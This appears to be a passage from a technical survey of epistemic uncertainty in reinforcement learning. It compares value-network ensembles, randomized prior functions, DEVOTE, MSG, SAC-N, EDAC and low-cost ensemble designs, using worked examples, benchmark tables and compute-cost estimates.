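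But when an agent must choose an action, the reward it loses is the difference between the value of the best action and the value of the one it took. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith et al., 2025) defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available decision, and epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which new data is expected to reduce it. If the loss is lost reward and the new data is the true value, the three beliefs have epistemic uncertainties of 0.083, 0.2 and 0, which are the values of perfect information.

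The framework of Alamri and colleagues does not cover this loss. It requires a loss for which only one report is optimal, and any average of reports must also be a possible report. Here the reports are two actions, which cannot be averaged, and the same action is best under all three beliefs. Their argument therefore links variance to the loss that trains the value function, but leaves open whether that loss should guide an agent's exploration. The decision-based measure fits the choice better, but it requires the values of the competing actions and the shape of the belief, and an ensemble of five estimates that shape poorly.

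## Does disagreement among trained value networks measure ignorance?

Adding members to an ensemble reduces sampling error, so the ensemble's variance approaches the variance across all possible training runs. This matches the posterior variance only if training turns random starting weights into draws from the posterior. Ordinary training generally does not do this, even in regression, where the targets are fixed rather than computed from a network's own predictions.

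### Starting weights that training never changes

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on one example, with features $(1,0)$ and target 3. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3 but does not change $w_2$, which has no effect on the training error. At a new input $(0.6,0.8)$, each member predicts $1.8+0.8\,w_2$, where $w_2$ is that member's random starting value. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the ensemble's variance is $0.64\alpha^2$. If a Bayesian prior gives each weight a standard deviation of $\tau$, the posterior variance is $0.64\tau^2$. With $\tau=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the ensemble's variance is 1% of the correct variance.

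Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for any linear model with more weights than training examples and noise-free targets. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that the training inputs leave undetermined. At a new input $x$,

$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2.$$

The ratio is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, so it depends on a setting that designers choose to make training stable, not to express a belief. Young checked the formula with 256-member ensembles, with 60 weights and 20 examples. As $\alpha$ varied over two and a half orders of magnitude, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%. The measured variance equalled the posterior variance only where $\alpha$ equalled $\tau$.

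In this example, the ensemble ranks inputs correctly because both formulas contain $\lVert Px\rVert^2$. Only the scale is wrong, and an exploring agent can offset that by changing the weight $c$ on its bonus. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong here. The ranking fails when some weights are more uncertain than others. If the prior variance is 1 for one undetermined weight and 0.01 for another, the ensemble still treats them as equally uncertain.

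Disagreement can also nearly vanish while the uncertainty remains. In another of Young's examples, every training input is 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the label is 1 with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a hidden fact that can't be inferred from the labels at input 0. The networks train on many such simulated problems, and the best prediction they can learn for input 1 is one half. In ensembles of eight, the disagreement, measured as mutual information, fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The members agree because they have all learned to predict one half.

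Value networks trained on the same dataset are closer to the linear example, in which the data leave some weights undetermined. But their predictions can also agree without evidence. If the agent has found no reward yet, every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states missing from the dataset.

### Errors that all members share

An ordinary ensemble varies the starting weights and the order of the training examples, but every member learns from the same data. Suppose the agent in the one-state world has tried the noisy action four times. If five tables each store the average of those four rewards, they all contain the same number, so their variance is zero, even though the error in that average has variance $27.6/4=6.9$. To capture this part of the uncertainty, members must train on different versions of the data, for example on rewards resampled with the bootstrap.

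Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure the two sources separately for classifiers. They train networks on many randomly reweighted copies of a dataset, with several random seeds for each copy, and split the total disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. They prove that, with unlimited data, the total disagreement approaches the Bayesian mutual information. In their experiments, the seeds account for most of the disagreement. They give this as the reason ordinary ensembles work well.

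The proof does not quite support that explanation, because it assumes that the data determine a single best set of parameters and that training finds it. Under those assumptions the seed makes no difference, so the members of an ordinary ensemble would not disagree. The theorem therefore justifies only the part of the disagreement that comes from the data, while ordinary ensembles measure the part caused by the seeds. In networks where the seeds matter, the two estimates may agree without either being close to the posterior.

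The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true function. If it cannot, all members may be wrong in the same way. For example, if the true function is $x^2$ and the members are straight lines fitted to plenty of data between 0 and 1, every member converges to the line $x-\tfrac16$. At $x=2$, they all predict 1.83 when the truth is 4, and their variance is zero.

Value learning also adds an error that the networks share. Suppose ten next actions are all worth 0, and each network's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If each network uses its highest prediction in its training target, that prediction is 1.54 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.59 across networks. Subtracting one standard deviation from the ensemble's mean still leaves an overestimate of 0.95. Adding more networks makes the estimate of the standard deviation more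 precise but doesn't reduce the average overestimate of 1.54.

### Prior functions

If the starting weights determine the spread where data are missing, the designer can control that spread directly. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed a way to do this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They add a fixed random function $p_k$ to each member, so that its prediction is $f_k+p_k$, and train only the network $f_k$ to make the sum fit the data. Where there are data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$ and the members agree. Elsewhere, $f_k$ need not cancel $p_k$, so the members can still disagree.

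For linear models with normal noise, this procedure produces exact posterior samples. Let the prior for the weights be normal with variance $\lambda$ and let the noise in the targets have variance $\sigma^2$. For each member, draw prior weights $\tilde\theta$ and add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every target to get $\tilde y_i$. Then find the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i - f_{\tilde\theta}(x_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

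The sum $\tilde\theta+\theta$ is a draw from the posterior. With a single unknown mean, one observation $y$ and $\lambda=\sigma^2=1$, the minimum is at $\theta=\tfrac12(\tilde y-\tilde\theta)$, so the sum is the average of $\tilde y$ and $\tilde\theta$. It has mean $y/2$ and variance $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, which are the correct posterior values. Half of that variance comes from the prior draw and half from the added noise, so an ensemble that omitted either one would have only half the correct variance.

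In the linear case, penalizing each member's weights for moving away from their random starting point produces the same posterior samples as using an additive prior function, but the two methods behave very differently in neural networks. Osband and colleagues tested both on a version of DeepSea in which the action that moves right varies from cell to cell. They used ensembles of 20, five seeds and up to 500,000 episodes, on grids from 5 to 60 rows. Only the additive prior scaled to large grids, and penalizing the weights did little or no better than an ensemble without a prior. The researchers suggest that a penalty on a huge number of weights controls the network's output poorly, whereas an additive function acts on the output directly.

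In the second test, agents had to swing up a pole on a cart. They were rewarded only when the pole was upright, balanced and centred, and were penalised for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions achieved a positive score. The ensemble without them failed, as did an agent that models the distribution of returns. Prior functions also made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, although that test used only three seeds.

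These results show that a prior function can keep an agent exploring before it has found any reward, but not that the spread has the right size. In the linear example at the start, if the prior function has standard deviation $\tau$ and the trainable weights start with standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance is $(\tau^2+\alpha^2)\lVert Px\rVert^2$. This is close to the posterior variance only if $\alpha$ is small compared with $\tau$ and $\tau$ reflects real knowledge about the values.

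### Controlling where the spread returns

A prior function's shape matters as much as its scale. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, which introduces the DEVOTE agent, demonstrates this on synthetic functions of one variable. The training inputs formed three tight clusters of 50 points on an interval of length 10. A plain ensemble of ten networks and an ensemble of ten networks with random prior networks both made confident but wrong predictions in the gaps between the clusters.

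The paper's plots suggest why. The random prior networks are almost straight lines over this interval, and the values of a straight line at three places determine it everywhere, so a trainable network that cancels such a line at the clusters will probably cancel it between them too.

DEVOTE instead uses a sum of many cosine waves with random frequencies and phases. Such a sum approximates a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The correlation between the values at two inputs is

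$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function changes. After one noise-free observation at distance $d$, the exact posterior keeps a share $1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$ of the prior variance. That is 22% at half a length scale, 63% at one length scale and 98% at two. With this prior, the networks stayed uncertain between the clusters, and increasingly so with distance from the data.

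The paper also reports tests on eight standard regression datasets, in which the middle third of the data along one input feature served as unfamiliar inputs. The detection score is the probability that an uncertainty estimate is higher for an unfamiliar, badly predicted input than for a familiar one. The other scores are correlations between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error.

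| Method | Detection, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, synthetic functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Random network prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Cosine prior, $\ell=0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Cosine prior, $\ell=0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The cosine prior is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but on real data the plain ensemble's spread follows the errors more closely. The training procedure may explain this. In the methods with priors, a separate network predicts the mean, and each trainable network learns only to cancel its prior at the training inputs, without using the labels. The spread in these methods therefore depends only on where the data lie, whereas the plain ensemble's predictions also differ where the function is hard to fit. The synthetic functions came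 from a Gaussian process with the same kind of correlation, so distance from the data is the right guide to uncertainty there, and the cosine prior does better on both measures.

### When members learn from each other's predictions

Value networks learn from targets that contain predictions, so it matters whose predictions are used. Osband and colleagues explain that a network's predictions can have too little variance if its targets are independent of it. Suppose the value of the next state has variance $\sigma^2$, and a model of the current state's value learns by squared error from independent draws of the next state's value. The squared error is smallest if the model always predicts the mean, so its variance is zero when it should be $\sigma^2$.

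In the corridor, the variance at $(2,a)$ is 0.405 because each of the five tables learns from its own entry for the untried action. If they all learned from the average entry, which is 0, the variance there would be zero. Uncertainty therefore reaches earlier states only if each ensemble member uses its own prediction in its target.

Many offline methods break this rule by computing one cautious target, such as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation or its lowest prediction, and training every member on it. In *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum showed that such shared targets can make value estimates too high. Their analysis uses the infinite-width limit, an idealized case in which the networks' training can be solved exactly.

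Let $r$ be the vector of rewards in the dataset, and let $q_i$ be the vector of member $i$'s values at the next state-action pairs. In this limit, a trained network's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its training targets plus a remainder that depends on its starting weights. The matrix $C$ contains the weights and the vector $e_i$ the remainders. The two training rules are then

$$\text{own targets:}\quad q_i \leftarrow C\,(r+\gamma q_i)+e_i, \qquad \text{shared targets:}\quad q_i \leftarrow C\,\big(r+\gamma(\bar q-\sigma_q)\big)+e_i,$$

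where $\bar q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The starting values have mean zero, and we assume that the updates converge. Writing $B=(I-\gamma C)^{-1}$ for the effect of repeated updates, the cautious value $\bar q-\sigma_q$ converges to

$$\text{own targets:}\quad BCr-\operatorname{sd}(Be_i), \qquad \text{shared targets:}\quad BCr-B\operatorname{sd}(e_i).$$

Own and shared targets differ only in the order of two operations. With own targets, the agent propagates the remainders back through time and then takes their standard deviation, which is never negative. With shared targets, it takes the standard deviations first and then propagates them back using the weights in $C$, some of which may be negative.

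Negative weights come from extrapolation. A straight line through the points $(1,y_1)$ and $(2,y_2)$ predicts $2y_1-y_2$ at 0, so lowering $y_2$ raises the prediction at 0. Suppose the remainders at two next pairs are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and the value of the first pair depends on the second with a discounted weight of −0.5. With shared targets, the penalty at the first pair is $0.1-0.5\times1=-0.4$, which is a bonus of 0.4 for uncertainty. With own targets, it is $\sqrt{0.01+0.25}=0.51$.

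In the tabular case, the weights are never negative, so shared targets can err only by being too cautious. In the corridor, both rules give the same cautious value, −0.64, at $(2,a)$. But own targets get it from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.64, while shared targets get it from a mean of −0.64 and a standard deviation of 0. With shared targets, the agent therefore has no variance left to use for other purposes, such as rejecting tasks.

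Ghasemipour and colleagues looked for such bonuses in small random environments with linear models, 25 transitions and $\gamma=0.5$. In 221 of 1,000 runs, at least one state-action pair received a bonus instead of a penalty. The failure is therefore easy to produce, but the count does not measure how many pairs it affects or how large the bonuses are.

In the formula for own targets, the rewards $r$ appear in the mean but not in the penalty. The trained spread therefore converges to only what remains of the members' starting differences, carried back along the recorded transitions. Young's result about regression thus also holds for TD learning. In a table whose data include all the next pairs, no starting differences remain, and the members converge to the same values however noisy the rewards were.

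### Shared and separate targets in offline learning

To test the difference, Ghasemipour and colleagues built an offline agent called MSG. Each value network in its ensemble learns from its own targets, and the policy maximizes the ensemble's mean minus four or eight standard deviations. In most tasks they also add a separate penalty that lowers the values of actions missing from the dataset. In the hardest tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze after training on recordings of a robot that wandered along other routes. IQL was the strongest earlier method.

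| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Agents trained with shared targets failed completely on these mazes at both ensemble sizes, whether they used the mean minus the standard deviation or the lowest prediction. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that the implementations differ by only two lines of code, so this comparison isolates the choice of target well.

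The evidence from easier tasks is mixed. On twelve datasets of simulated running and hopping, four members that shared their lowest prediction did as well as MSG. With 64 members, sharing the lowest prediction hurt performance on seven of the twelve, probably in part because the minimum of 64 predictions is much lower than the minimum of four. Four members that shared the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than a single network.

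The results support training each network on its own targets, but they don't show that the spread is accurate. The scores come from the best settings for each task, and those settings subtract at least four standard deviations. If the posterior were Gaussian and correct, the true value would fall more than four standard deviations below the mean in about one case in 30,000. Needing such a large multiple suggests that the spread is too small, that the multiple is compensating for errors shared by all the networks, or that the policy tends to select actions whose spread is too small by chance.

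### Uncertainty about temporal-difference errors

Value estimates can still be biased when each network is trained on its own targets. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) start from a consistency condition in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*. If a distribution over network parameters represents a belief about the environment, the mean and variance of each value must equal those of its Bellman target. If they differ, the estimates are biased, whatever the belief is.

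They then prove that common networks cannot meet the condition. Suppose the final layer has $n$ weights, and either only those weights are uncertain or the weights throughout the network vary independently. If more than $n+1$ state-action pairs have different mean predictions and nonzero TD errors, the estimated means and variances are biased. With 512 weights in the final layer, 514 such pairs are enough to cause this bias, and most environments have far more.

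Their remedy is to measure uncertainty about the TD error of a recorded transition:

$$\delta_\theta = r+\gamma\,Q_\theta(s',\pi(s'))-Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad \text{signal} = \operatorname{var}_\theta(\delta_\theta).$$

If the network's mean overestimates every value by $b$, the mean TD error is off by only $(\gamma-1)b$, or −0.1 for $b=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$. When the biases at consecutive states match, the bias of the variance is multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 0.0001 for the same $\gamma$. It can also shrink when the biases don't match, as long as they have the same sign and are not too different in size.

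The subtraction also removes genuine uncertainty. If two consecutive values share an unknown error with a standard deviation of 1, the TD error varies by only 0.01, so the bias is no smaller relative to the uncertainty the agent wants to measure. In the corridor, each of the five tables fits the recorded transitions exactly, so every TD error is zero after training and the signal disappears. The untried action has no recorded transition, so no TD error can be computed for it. In practice, the remaining signal reflects how imperfectly each network fits its own targets, which can guide exploration but is different from uncertainty about the value.

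An agent cannot use the signal to compare actions before taking them, because computing it requires a complete transition. Flennerhag and colleagues therefore give it as an extra reward to a separate exploration policy, whose value function adds up future signals. They report efficient exploration on DeepSea and Montezuma's Revenge.

### The prior function as a spurious reward

Prior functions cause a problem of their own under TD learning. Write $z$ for the index that selects a member, $g(s,a,z)$ for its prior function and $f(s,a,z)$ for its trainable part. The TD error of the sum is

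$$r+\gamma\,(f+g)(s',a',z)-(f+g)(s,a,z) = \tilde r+\gamma f(s',a',z)-f(s,a,z),$$

$$\tilde r = r+\gamma\,g(s',a',z)-g(s,a,z).$$

The trainable part therefore learns as though the reward were $\tilde r$. If the real reward is 0, $\gamma=0.9$, and the prior is 0.3 at the current state-action pair and −0.5 at the next one, the trainable part learns from a reward of −0.75 that is unrelated to the task.

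With exact learning, the extra terms do no harm because they cancel in pairs along a trajectory. Their discounted sum is $-g(s,a,z)$ at the starting pair, so the trainable part learns to offset the prior there. But a neural network has to learn this cancellation from noisy, approximate updates. If the prior has variance 1 and its values at consecutive pairs have correlation $\rho$, the extra reward has variance $1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\rho$. With $\gamma=0.99$, its standard deviation is 0.14 for $\rho=0.99$ and 1.41 for $\rho=0$. A short length scale preserves the spread between data points, but it also lowers $\rho$ and adds more of this noise to the targets.

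DEVOTE avoids the problem by splitting the value function into four parts:

$$Q(s,a,z) = b(s,a)+u(s,a,z)+c(s,a,z)+g(s,a,z).$$

The base network $b$ learns the mean value from the real rewards by ordinary TD learning. The corrector $c$ learns to predict $-g$ at visited pairs, so $g+c$ is close to zero there and may be large elsewhere. The network $u$ carries this remainder back from later steps, using the target

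$$u(s,a,z)\leftarrow \gamma\,(g+c+u)(s',a',z).$$

Each part has its own loss, so one part can't offset errors in another. In the corridor, $g+c$ is zero at the visited pairs and a random number $x$ at $(3,b)$. The uncertain part $g+c+u$ is then $0.9x$ at $(2,a)$ and $0.81x$ at $(1,a)$, as in the original tables.

The drawback of this separation is that the spread of $g$, $c$ and $u$ cannot reflect how noisy the rewards are, because none of them receives a reward. The corrector's target is a fixed function without noise, which the corrector can learn from a few visits. After those visits, the spread in the one-state world would be just as small for the noisy action as for the steady one, although it takes about 110 tries to estimate the noisy action's mean accurately.

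*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* compares the split loss with ordinary TD learning for a fixed policy that swings up a pole on a cart. The critics trained for two million steps, with three seeds and five length scales. The reference values were averages of 16 simulated runs. At every length scale, the split loss better separated rarely visited states from familiar ones, and the spread of its critics correlated more strongly with the value error. Under ordinary TD learning, the spread was nearly the same everywhere.

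On a simulated running robot, the improvement appeared only for length scales of 2.5 or more. Ordinary TD learning overestimated values on this task, especially at short length scales, which fits the calculated variance of the extra reward. Both methods predicted values poorly in some rarely visited states, and the reference value sometimes fell more than one predicted standard deviation from the prediction. The split loss makes the spread a better guide to where data are missing, but the spread is still not a reliable error bar.

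### Absolute values in place of signed ones

For exploration, DEVOTE replaces the remainder $g+c$ in the target for $u$ with its absolute value and uses the average over $z$ as a bonus. Absolute remainders cannot cancel as they accumulate, so they give a stronger and more stable signal than signed ones. However, $Q(\cdot,z)$ is then no longer a plausible value function, so the method no longer estimates a posterior. Signed remainders preserve a distribution over value functions, from which an agent could draw samples or compute covariances.

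The change has the same effect as adding standard deviations instead of variances. On the 100-step route, the signed sum of the errors has a standard deviation of 1 if they are independent and 10 if they are identical. If the errors are normal, the sum of their absolute values averages 8.0 in both cases. The bonus therefore measures how much unfamiliar territory lies ahead, but not whether the errors there would cancel or reinforce each other.

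This signal worked well in tests that had no task reward and measured the share of states an agent reached, using five seeds. DEVOTE reached more of a spiral maze and of the running robot's possible velocities than any competing method, and it matched the best of them on DeepSea. An ensemble with ordinary prior networks, which followed one randomly chosen member per episode, did well in the maze but gained little elsewhere. Its poor result on DeepSea seems to conflict with that of Osband and colleagues, but the new test ran for only 10,000 episodes on a 50-row grid, while theirs ran for up to 500,000. DEVOTE also had the highest return after 40 million steps in two harder tasks with rewards, one in a maze and one with a robot arm.

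Removing parts of the method one at a time shows that the spread is only one reason for its success. In the spiral maze, the most important part was a periodic reset that blends the weights of $u$ and the exploring policy with random ones. Without resets, these networks gradually stop adapting as the unexplored region moves. The cosine prior mattered most for the running robot and little on DeepSea, where each cell has its own input and almost any random function works.

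The length scale, which determines how far from its data the agent's uncertainty estimate stays low, also needed tuning. It was chosen separately for each environment, from four candidates, according to how well the agent explored. It was 1 in three environments and 7.5 in the other two. In a new environment, it would have to be chosen before the agent explored.

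## What do ensembles and other sampling methods cost?

If each ensemble member learns from its own targets, it needs its own weights, predictions and updates, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of members $N$. Training time often grows much less, because one graphics processor (GPU) can train many small networks side by side.

### One training step with N networks

At each training step, MSG, the offline agent of Ghasemipour and colleagues, draws a batch of recorded transitions. Its policy, a separate network, picks an action in each next state. Each of the $N$ value networks has a target network, a slowly updated copy of itself, which predicts the value of that action. The value networks then predict the values of the recorded actions and adjust their weights to reduce their errors. Finally, the policy picks actions in the recorded states, all $N$ value networks evaluate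 them, and the policy shifts toward actions for which the mean prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation is high.

As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes if it adjusts the weights, and as much as one if it only finds how the value changes with the action. Computing the targets then takes the equivalent of $N$ forward passes, updating the value networks takes $3N$, and updating the policy takes $2N$, for a total of $6N$. MSG's optional penalty on actions missing from the data adds about $3N$.

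Training stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its copy in the target network, and two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. A network with 14 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 units and one output has 135,681 weights. At four bytes per number, one such network needs 2.2 megabytes and 500 need 1.1 gigabytes. Gradients and intermediate results take additional memory, which also grows with $N$.

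Networks that use their own targets can train in parallel without exchanging anything. The policy update requires pooling the networks' predictions, and so does computing shared targets. The training steps must run in sequence, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. MSG takes two million steps on the maze tasks and three million on the simulated running, hopping and walking robots.

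Acting can take much less compute than training. MSG's policy chooses an action in a single pass, without evaluating the value networks. An agent that takes the action with the highest $\bar Q + c\,\sigma$ needs $N$ passes per decision. If the agent instead follows a single member for a whole episode, it needs only one pass per decision.

### Why SAC-N used 500 networks

The largest ensembles in offline learning come from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021). The paper extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, from two value networks to $N$ and trains them all on the lowest of their predictions. The resulting agent, SAC-N, averaged a score of 84.5 on 18 robot datasets, compared with 73.7 for CQL, a leading method that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. But SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks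 on some hopping datasets. Five or fewer were enough on datasets that recorded another agent's whole training history and so contained more varied behavior.

They also measured the cost on a hopping dataset, using one GPU. EDAC is their successor to SAC-N.

| Agent | Seconds per 1,000 steps | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, 2 networks | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N, 500 networks | 44.1 | 5.1 |
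| EDAC, under 50 networks | 30.8 | 1.8 |

Training 250 times as many networks takes only about twice as long, probably because two small networks leave most of the GPU idle. Three million steps take 37 hours instead of 18.

This advantage disappears when the networks are large enough to fill the GPU. Ghasemipour and colleagues reached that limit on RL Unplugged, a benchmark where the usual networks have about 60 times as many weights as theirs. To train on a single GPU, they kept their 64 small networks, which together are about the size of one usual network. MSG still matched or beat the best earlier methods on every task except making a humanoid robot run, which seems to require a larger network.

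SAC-N's size partly reflects how cautious it needs to be. If the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of $N$ is on average about

$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The minimum therefore subtracts 0.6 standard deviations with two networks, 1.6 with ten and 3.0 with 500. Subtracting four, the smaller of the two multiples used in MSG, would take about 19,000 networks.

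An agent can instead subtract three standard deviations from the mean prediction, with any number of networks. With five networks, the result varies by about 1.1 true standard deviations from one ensemble to another, compared with about 0.4 for the minimum of 500. About 40 networks would match the precision of that minimum. So if the predictions are roughly normal, most of the 500 networks only make the estimate more cautious, which a larger multiplier could do without more networks.

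### Diversified ensembles and uncertainty sets

An and colleagues have another explanation for the large ensembles. Near a recorded action $a$, where the networks agree, the variance after a small step of length $k$ in direction $w$ is approximately

$$\operatorname{var}\big(Q(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top \operatorname{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q\big)\, w.$$

If the networks' slopes have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.05 in another, a step of 0.5 produces a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first direction but only 0.025 in the second. The policy can therefore drift in the second direction almost without penalty.

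EDAC adds a term to the training loss that pushes the networks' gradients apart by penalizing the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs. The computation for this term grows only linearly with $N$, because for gradients $g_i$ of length one, the sum over ordered pairs equals $\lVert\sum_i g_i\rVert^2 - N$, which requires only the total gradient. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the 18 datasets and used fewer than 50 networks on the hopping tasks. On a small dataset of 25 human demonstrations with a robot hand, it scored 52.1, compared with 9.5 for SAC-N. However, the weight on the new term partly determines the spread, so the spread is harder to interpret as a posterior variance.

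*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) criticizes taking the ensemble's minimum for each action because this ignores how the values of different actions vary together. Suppose one network values two actions at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for each action, although choosing between them with equal probability is worth 0.5 under both networks. The paper's agent, ERSAC, instead finds the worst case within a set of plausible value vectors. In one version, this set is an ellipsoid defined by the ensemble's mean and covariance.

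With 1,000 recorded transitions from a simulated moon lander, SAC-N scored 69 and the ellipsoid version scored 97. With 100,000 transitions, they scored 98 and 104. Replacing the ellipsoid version's ensemble with an epinet gave scores of 97 and 106, and Chenreddy and Delage report that the epinet needed much less computation. The large gain on the small dataset therefore came with the ellipsoid, not the epinet. But the ellipsoid covers only 90% of the ensemble members, so some of that gain may come from less caution rather than from the covariance.

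### Dropout and sampled weights

Dropout switches off a random part of a network in each pass, and the variance over $T$ passes on the same input is the uncertainty estimate. Only one network needs training and storing, and the passes can run in parallel as one large batch. However, an agent that uses the variance in its training targets needs $T$ passes for every next state-action pair at every step. Estimating the variance with a relative standard error of 14% takes 100 passes or 100 ensemble members, so dropout needs less memory than an ensemble for this estimate but about as much computation.

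The variance also does not necessarily shrink as the agent collects more data. Suppose a table stores the value of an action as a single weight $w$, and dropout either sets it to zero or doubles it, with equal probability. If the rewards average 2, the squared error is smallest at $w=1$. The prediction is then 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, whether the agent has seen ten rewards or ten million. A large network can reduce this variance by spreading a value over many units, but the amount of data does not determine how far it falls.

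The scores of the offline agent UWAC are limited evidence for dropout. UWAC uses dropout to give uncertain training targets less weight, and it builds on BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores of 50.4 for UWAC and 38.8 for BEAR on 15 robot datasets. Both scored well below the best ensemble methods, but BEAR's constraint on the policy may explain much of that gap.

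To draw weights from an approximate posterior, an agent can fit a separate normal distribution to each weight. It then stores a mean and a standard deviation for each one, which takes twice the memory of a single network. Every draw requires sampling a full set of weights and running a forward pass. Draws can run in parallel only if the GPU can hold all the sampled sets of weights at once.

Markov chain methods, such as the Langevin sampling that did well in the joint-prediction tests, draw samples one after another. Nearby samples are similar, so the agent must take many steps between the ones it keeps. It must also store each sample it keeps. Several chains can run in parallel, but each needs its own initial period before its samples stop depending on its starting point. In value learning, the targets also change as the policy changes, so old samples become outdated.

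Treating only the last layer as uncertain, as O'Donoghue and colleagues do in their local term, uses fewer computing resources. With 256 features, the layer's covariance matrix has 32,896 distinct entries, and a formula gives the variance without sampling.

### Sharing one network among the members

The members of a multi-head ensemble share one body and have separate output layers, so the ensemble takes little more computation than a single network. But if the body gives an unvisited state the same features as a familiar one, the heads' predictions will vary as little for the unvisited state as for the familiar one.

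A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes $K$ inputs and produces $K$ outputs. In training, the inputs are different examples, and each output learns to predict the target for its own input. To estimate uncertainty, the agent repeats one input $K$ times and gets $K$ predictions in a single pass. The subnetworks that produce these predictions compete for the same hidden units, and Nguyen and colleagues cite reports that MIMO networks have difficulty fitting more than two subnetworks.

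BatchEnsemble (2020), a method from supervised learning, gives each member its own scaling of a shared weight matrix $W$. For a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, member $k$ uses

$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^\top),$$

where $v_k$ has $m$ entries, $s_k$ has $n$, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The product $v_k s_k^\top$ is a matrix of rank one. The network never has to build $W_k$, since it can multiply the inputs by $v_k$, apply $W$ and multiply the outputs by $s_k$.

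Nguyen and colleagues' rank-one MIMO network, published in 2024 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, uses the same layer in a value function. Random signs in the vectors make the members differ at the start of training. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten members need 70,656 weights, compared with 655,360 for ten separate layers.

For ten members of the network with 135,681 weights, the costs relative to a single network are as follows:

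| Design | Weights | Arithmetic for ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 10 | 10 |
| Ten heads on one body | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| MIMO | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| BatchEnsemble or rank-one MIMO | 1.11 | about 10 |

The last design saves memory but not arithmetic, because $W$ must process a differently scaled input for each member. Nguyen and colleagues found that forward-pass time barely changed as the ensemble grew, but this again depends on spare GPU capacity. They also mention splitting each training batch among the members. Splitting removes the extra arithmetic from the predictions for recorded actions, but each member then learns from fewer transitions per step, and the shared minimum in the target still requires every member's prediction.

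### Do cheap ensembles match full ones?

Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the separate networks in MSG with methods that need less compute, namely a multi-head ensemble, a MIMO network or BatchEnsemble. On the simulated running, hopping and walking robots, these replacements were competitive with leading methods when they had four members, and BatchEnsemble did best of the three. On the mazes, where separate networks had beaten all earlier methods, the replacements failed in most of the eight settings with both four and 64 members. These runs used two seeds per setting, compared with five for separate networks, but chance is unlikely to explain failure in most settings.

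Shared weights may be the reason. Correcting one member's error changes the shared weights, which shifts the other members' predictions and therefore their next targets. Over millions of steps, the members' errors can become linked even though each member has its own targets. A long maze requires many accurate backups in a row, so linked errors have more chances to do damage.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues look much more favorable to ensembles that use little compute. They compared their agent with several others on 15 datasets from the same three robots, with four seeds each. The last two rows are averages of the scores that An and colleagues report for the same datasets.

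| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| EDAC, ten networks | 71.2 |
| PBRL, separate networks | 74.4 |
| Rank-one MIMO, 2 to 20 members | 83.6 |
| SAC-N, up to 500 networks | 82.5 |
| EDAC, up to about 50 networks | 82.9 |

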